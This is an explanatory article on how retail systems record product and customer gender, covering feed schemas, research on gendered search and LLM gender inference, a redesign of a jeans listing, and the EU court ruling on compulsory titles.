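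OpenAI's *Feed Reference* covers the product data that shops send to ChatGPT. The gender field has the same three values, but shops can leave it empty. OpenAI treats an unrecognised value as no gender, so sending "non-binary" has the same effect as leaving the field empty.

Schema.org is a shared vocabulary that websites use to label facts for search engines. Its *suggestedGender* property takes free text, with "male", "female" and "unisex" as examples. Between 10,000 and 100,000 web domains used the property as of August 2026.

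Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, treats "target gender" as an attribute of the product. Its category path for a shirt is Apparel & Accessories > Clothing > Clothing Tops > Shirts, with no men's or women's branch. Shops can customise the default entries for such attributes. But a Shopify shop that lists clothes on Google has to send one of Google's three gender values, according to Google's *Fixing Merchant Center disapprovals for product data quality violations*.

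| System | Values | Required? | If blank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | "male", "female", "unisex" | Yes, for most clothing and accessories | The product may not show, or may perform worse |
| OpenAI | "male", "female", "unisex" | No | No gender supplied |
| Schema.org | Free text | No | No gender supplied |
| Shopify | Default entries that shops can customise | No, unless the shop lists clothes on Google | Google's rules apply to listings there |

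Amazon isn't in the table because it defines its fields separately for each product type. Sellers look up the current definition through its Product Type Definitions interface, much as eBay's sellers look up item specifics.

The limit of one value per product is a bigger problem than the lack of a "non-binary" value. Google has this limit, as does GS1 Australia's *Target Consumer Gender*, a field in a catalogue for suppliers. A shop that markets jeans to several groups has to send "unisex", which can hide the sizing. Google combines gender with size and age group to standardise the sizes that shoppers see. One of its examples is a logo t-shirt with gender "unisex", size "M" and size system "US". A men's M and a women's M differ, so shoppers can't tell from those three values how big the shirt is.

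Google also suggests adding terms such as "Non-binary fit" to a title or description so that shoppers who search for those words can find the product. Such terms don't describe a cut, so the listing still needs measurements.

### How a label spreads

A shop may not have chosen its gender labels. Shopify's *Category metafields* explains that its AI predictions add some attributes by default, and Shopify can detect attribute values from a product's description and images. If target gender is among these attributes, the catalogue can list a gender that a model guessed from a photo.

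Other software then reuses the label. Bloomreach, which sells search and marketing software to shops, lists a product's gender as an input to search ranking, filters, personalised results, recommendations and email campaigns. Some of these also involve a customer's "gender preferences".

A non-binary shopper might buy women's jeans because they fit. The software could then infer a preference for women's products, rank them higher in the shopper's next search and choose them for the next email. If a language model writes that email, it may receive the jeans' label, "women", as a fact about the customer and recommend a jacket "for her".

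Labels can also get lost between systems. commercetools, another supplier of shop software, tells clients to store gender on each variant if they want to send it to OpenAI, but Bloomreach's search tool reads gender only at the product level. A shop using both that sells one style of jeans in men's and women's sizes could therefore send the right label to ChatGPT while its own search engine ignores it.

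### Gendered titles on Amazon

In *Gender Representation Across Online Retail Products*, Pessach and Poblete (2024) analysed about 8.9 million Amazon products from June 2022. Both worked at Amazon and used its internal catalogue. They included only products whose titles had a gendered word such as "women's", or an inclusive one such as "unisex" or "kids".

Of these products, 48% were for women or girls, 25% for men or boys, and 27% were inclusive. The sample left out products that mention no gender, which make up most of Amazon's catalogue, so these percentages don't describe the catalogue as a whole. The definition of "inclusive" is also generous, because it covers titles that mention both "boys" and "girls", the kind of wording that the eBay study counted as excluding non-binary people.

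The words in listings for children's products matched common gender stereotypes. "Princess", "unicorn" and "purse" were typical of girls' products, and "truck", "dinosaur" and "construction" were typical of boys' products. Inclusive products had words such as "educational toy", "wooden" and "learning".

Pessach and Poblete then tested whether a language system would learn these associations. They trained word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words around it, on all the children's toys in the sample, and a second set on the inclusive toys alone. The similarity of "STEM toys" (science and technology toys) to "girl" and to "boy" differed by 0.169 in the first set and 0.039 in the second. A broader measure of gender bias, on which 0 means none, fell from 1.17 to 0.60.

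This is fairly good evidence that product text can teach a model gender stereotypes. It doesn't show that rewriting the text would remove them, because the two sets contained different toys. A catalogue with more puzzles and fewer princess costumes would produce less gendered embeddings without any rewriting.

### Visual search for non-binary clothing

Visual search lets a shopper upload a photo and see similar products, so it might seem to avoid the problem of labels. *Marching with the Pink Parade* (Jaiswal and Mukherjee, 2022) tested three visual search services in 2021 with 112 clothing photos from Pinterest. The researchers sorted the photos into male-centric, female-centric and non-binary clothing with help from a fashion design expert, then uploaded each one to all three services. Fifteen people rated the relevance of the top five results on a scale from 1 to 5.

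| Service | Male-centric | Female-centric | Non-binary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon StyleSnap | 3.65 | 3.43 | 2.75 |
| Beagle.Vision | 3.54 | 3.64 | 3.33 |
| Lykdat | 4.09 | 4.06 | 3.39 |

Non-binary clothing had the lowest rating on all three. In one case, Amazon recognised dungarees on women, but for dungarees on men it returned overalls for shipyard workers and beekeepers.

The dungarees are the most useful example because the type of garment was the same and only the wearer differed. The averages in the table compare different clothes, since the non-binary group included dungarees while the other groups included t-shirts or tops. A plain t-shirt may be easier to match whoever wears it. All 15 raters identified as male or female, so the ratings don't show how satisfied non-binary shoppers would be. The services have probably changed since 2021.

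Jaiswal and Mukherjee want the services to add a gender-neutral or non-binary clothing section, but their own findings suggest it would be hard to fill. When raters labelled the results for the non-binary photos as "male only", "female only" or "non-binary", they chose "non-binary" most often, but only 47% of the time. People evidently disagree about which clothes belong in such a section, whereas dimensions such as waist size can be measured.

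### Toy searches after the labels have gone

Removing gendered departments doesn't remove gender from search. Raj and Ekstrand (2022), in *Fire Dragon and Unicorn Princess*, compared Amazon with Target, an American chain that had stopped sorting toys by gender. They took lists of stereotyped toys from earlier research and campaigns, typed each toy into both search boxes, and recorded the suggestions. Typing "cars for" could bring up "cars for boys". On both sites, the suggested genders matched the stereotypes far more often than chance would explain.

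They also searched for each toy "for kids", "for boys" and "for girls", and checked which gendered search had more products in common with the neutral one. They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of products in both lists by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Of the toys that each site tied most closely to one gender, 97% on Amazon and 72% on Target fitted gender stereotypes. Target's figure is less reliable. Many of its scores were exactly 0, 0.33 or 0.5, which suggests short lists of results where one product can change the score a lot. The site also tied cupcake makers and a "princess sword" to boys, which doesn't fit the usual stereotypes.

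The study has no results from before Target's change, so it can't establish whether the change helped. It does show that stereotyped suggestions can persist without a "boys" aisle. Product titles, brand descriptions and past searches still contain words like "boys".

Since 2024, California's Assembly Bill 1084 has required department store retailers with at least 500 employees in the state to have a gender-neutral area with a reasonable selection of toys and childcare items, whether or not companies have traditionally marketed them to girls or boys. Stores can keep separate boys' and girls' sections, and can call the neutral one what they like. The fine is up to $250 for a first violation and $500 for later ones. The law applies only to physical stores and leaves out clothing, so it doesn't affect a website's search or how the site categorises clothes.

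### Guessing a shopper's gender from purchases

A shop could skip the label and let a model infer what each customer wants. In *The LLM Wears Prada*, Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025) show that one such inference is unreliable. They gave five language models the purchase histories of 3,449 Amazon customers in the United States and asked whether each buyer was male or female.

The models scored between 0.67 and 0.70 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. About half of the customers were women, so random guessing would have scored around 0.5. Telling the models not to rely on stereotypes lowered their scores by less than 0.01 on average and made them decline to answer in 2% to 7% of cases.

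The models' explanations were often poor. One model took tooth whitener and skin cleanser as signs that a customer was a woman, although 17% of the men in the data had bought such products. It treated books as neutral for one customer and as feminine for another. All five models associated vehicle lift kits with men, but women in this dataset were more likely to have bought them.

The model would have misclassified every non-binary customer, because the prompt offered only two answers. Luca and colleagues excluded the 2.5% of people in the original dataset who hadn't answered "male" or "female", and acknowledge this as a limitation. A third answer wouldn't have helped much, because a list of products such as socks and phone cases doesn't identify a person as non-binary, and a model would need a new stereotype to guess from it.

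Most shops also don't need to guess a customer's gender. Someone who has bought three pairs of straight jeans with a 76 cm waist probably wants to see more of them, and the recommendation system can use those purchases directly.

### A new record for one pair of jeans

The redesign below splits "women's" into the separate facts it stands for. The jeans and their measurements are invented.

| Field | Old record | New record |
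| --- | --- | --- |
| Title | Women's straight jeans | High-rise straight jeans |
| Category | Women > Jeans | Jeans |
| Department | Women | (no longer used) |
| Cut | (none) | High rise, straight leg, curved waistband |
| Measurements | (none) | Waist 78 cm, hips 104 cm, inseam 76 cm |
| Size system | (none) | US women's |
| Size | 10 | 10 |
| Marketed audience | (none) | Women; men |
| Source of audience | (none) | Chosen by the shop |

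**Size system and audience** are separate because they can differ. This shop markets the jeans to men as well as women, but the "10" on the label is a women's size. Schema.org already allows this separation. Its *WearableSizeGroupEnumeration* lists size groups such as men's, misses (standard women's sizes), petite and maternity, and *sizeGroup* lets a shop combine several. But only a few domains, fewer than 1,000, used the list as of July 2026.

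The audience field accepts several values, and one of them should be "everyone", for products the shop doesn't aim at any gender. These products have to appear whichever audience a shopper selects. Otherwise, a person who ticks "women" would miss every pair of jeans marked "everyone", and sellers would soon avoid the label.

Gender becomes an optional filter. A shopper who opens "Jeans" sees all of them without having to choose a gender, and can narrow the list by waist, rise, size system or marketed audience. People who want women's jeans can still get them with one click.

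The description tool should receive the cut, measurements and size system, but not the marketed audience. If it receives "women; men" as the audience, it may well write "perfect for men and women". The size system already includes the only gendered fact a buyer needs.

The shop still has to translate the record for other companies. Google accepts only one gender value, so the shop would send "unisex" and should include "US women's 10" in the title. For OpenAI, the shop could send "unisex" or leave the gender field blank. OpenAI's size system field needs special setup and accepts "US" but not "US women's". However, its variant options are free text, so the shop can put "US women's 10" and "76 cm inseam" there.

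### Moving old listings

A shop can't fill these fields for a million old listings overnight, and it doesn't have to. It can migrate them in stages:

1. Copy the old department into "marketed audience" and record where the value came from. Keep the original until the new search works.
2. Fill in the size system where the brand or seller has stated it. "Women" usually means women's sizing, but the shop should mark that as a guess until somebody confirms it.
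3. Add cut and measurements from brands' own data, starting with the bestsellers. Leave unknown values blank.
4. Turn pages such as "Women > Jeans" into saved filters at the same web addresses, so that bookmarks and links from search engines still work.
5. Regenerate descriptions that a model wrote from the old department, since their text still says "made for women".

A model can help with the third step by reading "high rise" from a brand's description and putting it in the right field. It shouldn't estimate a waist measurement from a photo. For second-hand goods, the shop may only be able to ask sellers for measurements on new listings and wait for the old ones to sell or expire.

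### Testing that search still works

Before launch, the shop can take a few hundred common searches from its logs, such as "women's jeans", "mens jeans 32" and "jeans". It should add less common ones, such as "unisex jeans" and "androgynous jeans". Reviewers then mark which of the first 20 results from each system, old and new, are relevant, without knowing which system produced them. Removing the department shouldn't make the results for "women's jeans" worse.

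Raj and Ekstrand's overlap measure can check whether a search that names no gender defaults to one. Suppose each search returns 40 products. If "jeans" shares 30 with "men's jeans" and 10 with "women's jeans", the similarities are 30/50 = 0.60 and 10/70 = 0.14. The neutral search then returns mostly the same products as the men's search, even though the category tree no longer has a men's section. The shop should compare this result with the mix of jeans it stocks, since a shop that sells mainly men's jeans would get a similar result from a fair search engine.

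After that, the shop can show the new design to a random half of its visitors and compare purchases, returns and searches that end without a click. Small effects on sales take many visitors to detect. If 3.0% of visitors normally buy something, detecting a fall to 2.9% takes about 449,000 visitors for each design, by the earlier formula for the number of participants. A large marketplace gets that many quickly, but a small shop might wait years. The test would also reveal almost nothing about non-binary shoppers, who are too few to noticeably change the totals, so the shop should also have some of them try both designs.

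### The commercial case for gendered departments

Departments exist largely because they save shoppers time. Someone looking for jeans in women's sizes can skip half the stock with one click, without knowing their hip measurement or what "rise" means. Google gives the same reason for its gender field, which lets shoppers filter their results. Replacing "women's" with five measurements would be worse for most customers, and probably for many non-binary ones too.

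The redesign keeps that shortcut as a filter, but no published experiment appears to have compared sales using a filter with sales using a branch of the category tree. Google and the software companies say that gender data improves search. That's plausible, but it only justifies recording gender, not making every shopper choose one. Shopify's category path for shirts shows that a large platform can organise clothing without gendered branches, but not how this affects sales, especially since individual shops can still put "Men" and "Women" in their own menus.

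A separate "unisex" section is a riskier change. If a shop fills it with straight-cut t-shirts and hoodies in men's sizes, people with wider hips or narrower shoulders will find little that fits. A shop can check for this by counting the cuts and size systems in the section. Tagging suitable products from the men's and women's departments with "everyone" avoids the problem, as long as each listing still states its sizing.

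Someone has to measure every size of every style, and wrong measurements lead to returns. A small shop may do better to keep its departments, let a product appear in both, and publish one good size chart. That would already help the non-binary shopper who wants to see all the jeans.

### When a customer record needs gender

A shop can usually sell jeans without knowing the buyer's gender, because other information does each job better:

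| Purpose | What to ask for instead |
| --- | --- |
| Greeting a customer | The name they want the shop to use |
| Finding the right size | Measurements, or the sizes they usually buy |
| Recommending clothes | Which departments or cuts they want to see |
| Writing about the customer to someone else | Pronouns, as an optional setting |

An airline may still have to pass on the sex marker in a passport for border checks, and hospitals and bias testers sometimes need information about sex or gender too.

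European law has made it harder to justify asking customers for a gendered title by default. SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online, required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, a French association that fights discrimination against LGBTQ+ people, complained to France's data protection authority, which rejected the complaint. Mousse appealed to France's highest administrative court, which asked the EU Court of Justice to interpret the GDPR.

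A company can process personal data if it needs the data to perform a contract. In case C-394/23, the Court of Justice held on January 9, 2025, that a title used to personalise messages doesn't meet this condition, because a railway can carry a passenger without it and can use a neutral greeting. SNCF Connect had also mentioned services such as night-train carriages reserved for women. The Court answered that a company could ask only the passengers who want such a service.

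Companies can also rely on a "legitimate interest", and marketing can be one. But the Court set limits that make a compulsory title hard to justify on this basis. The company must tell customers what the interest is when it collects the data, and use only the data that is strictly necessary. Customers' rights can still outweigh the interest, particularly where there is a risk of discrimination based on gender identity. The Court left the French court to apply these rules to the facts.

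Under the ruling, a shop can still offer an optional title field for customers who like to be called "Madame". The ruling also doesn't cover the label on a pair of jeans, because that isn't personal data. But its reasoning suggests that adding "Mx" to a compulsory list wouldn't be enough, since the company would still be requiring a title it doesn't need.

If a shop deleted the question and inferred gender from purchases, that would be worse than asking. The customer could no longer see or correct the answer, and the models that Luca and colleagues tested were often wrong even about people who had described themselves as male or female.
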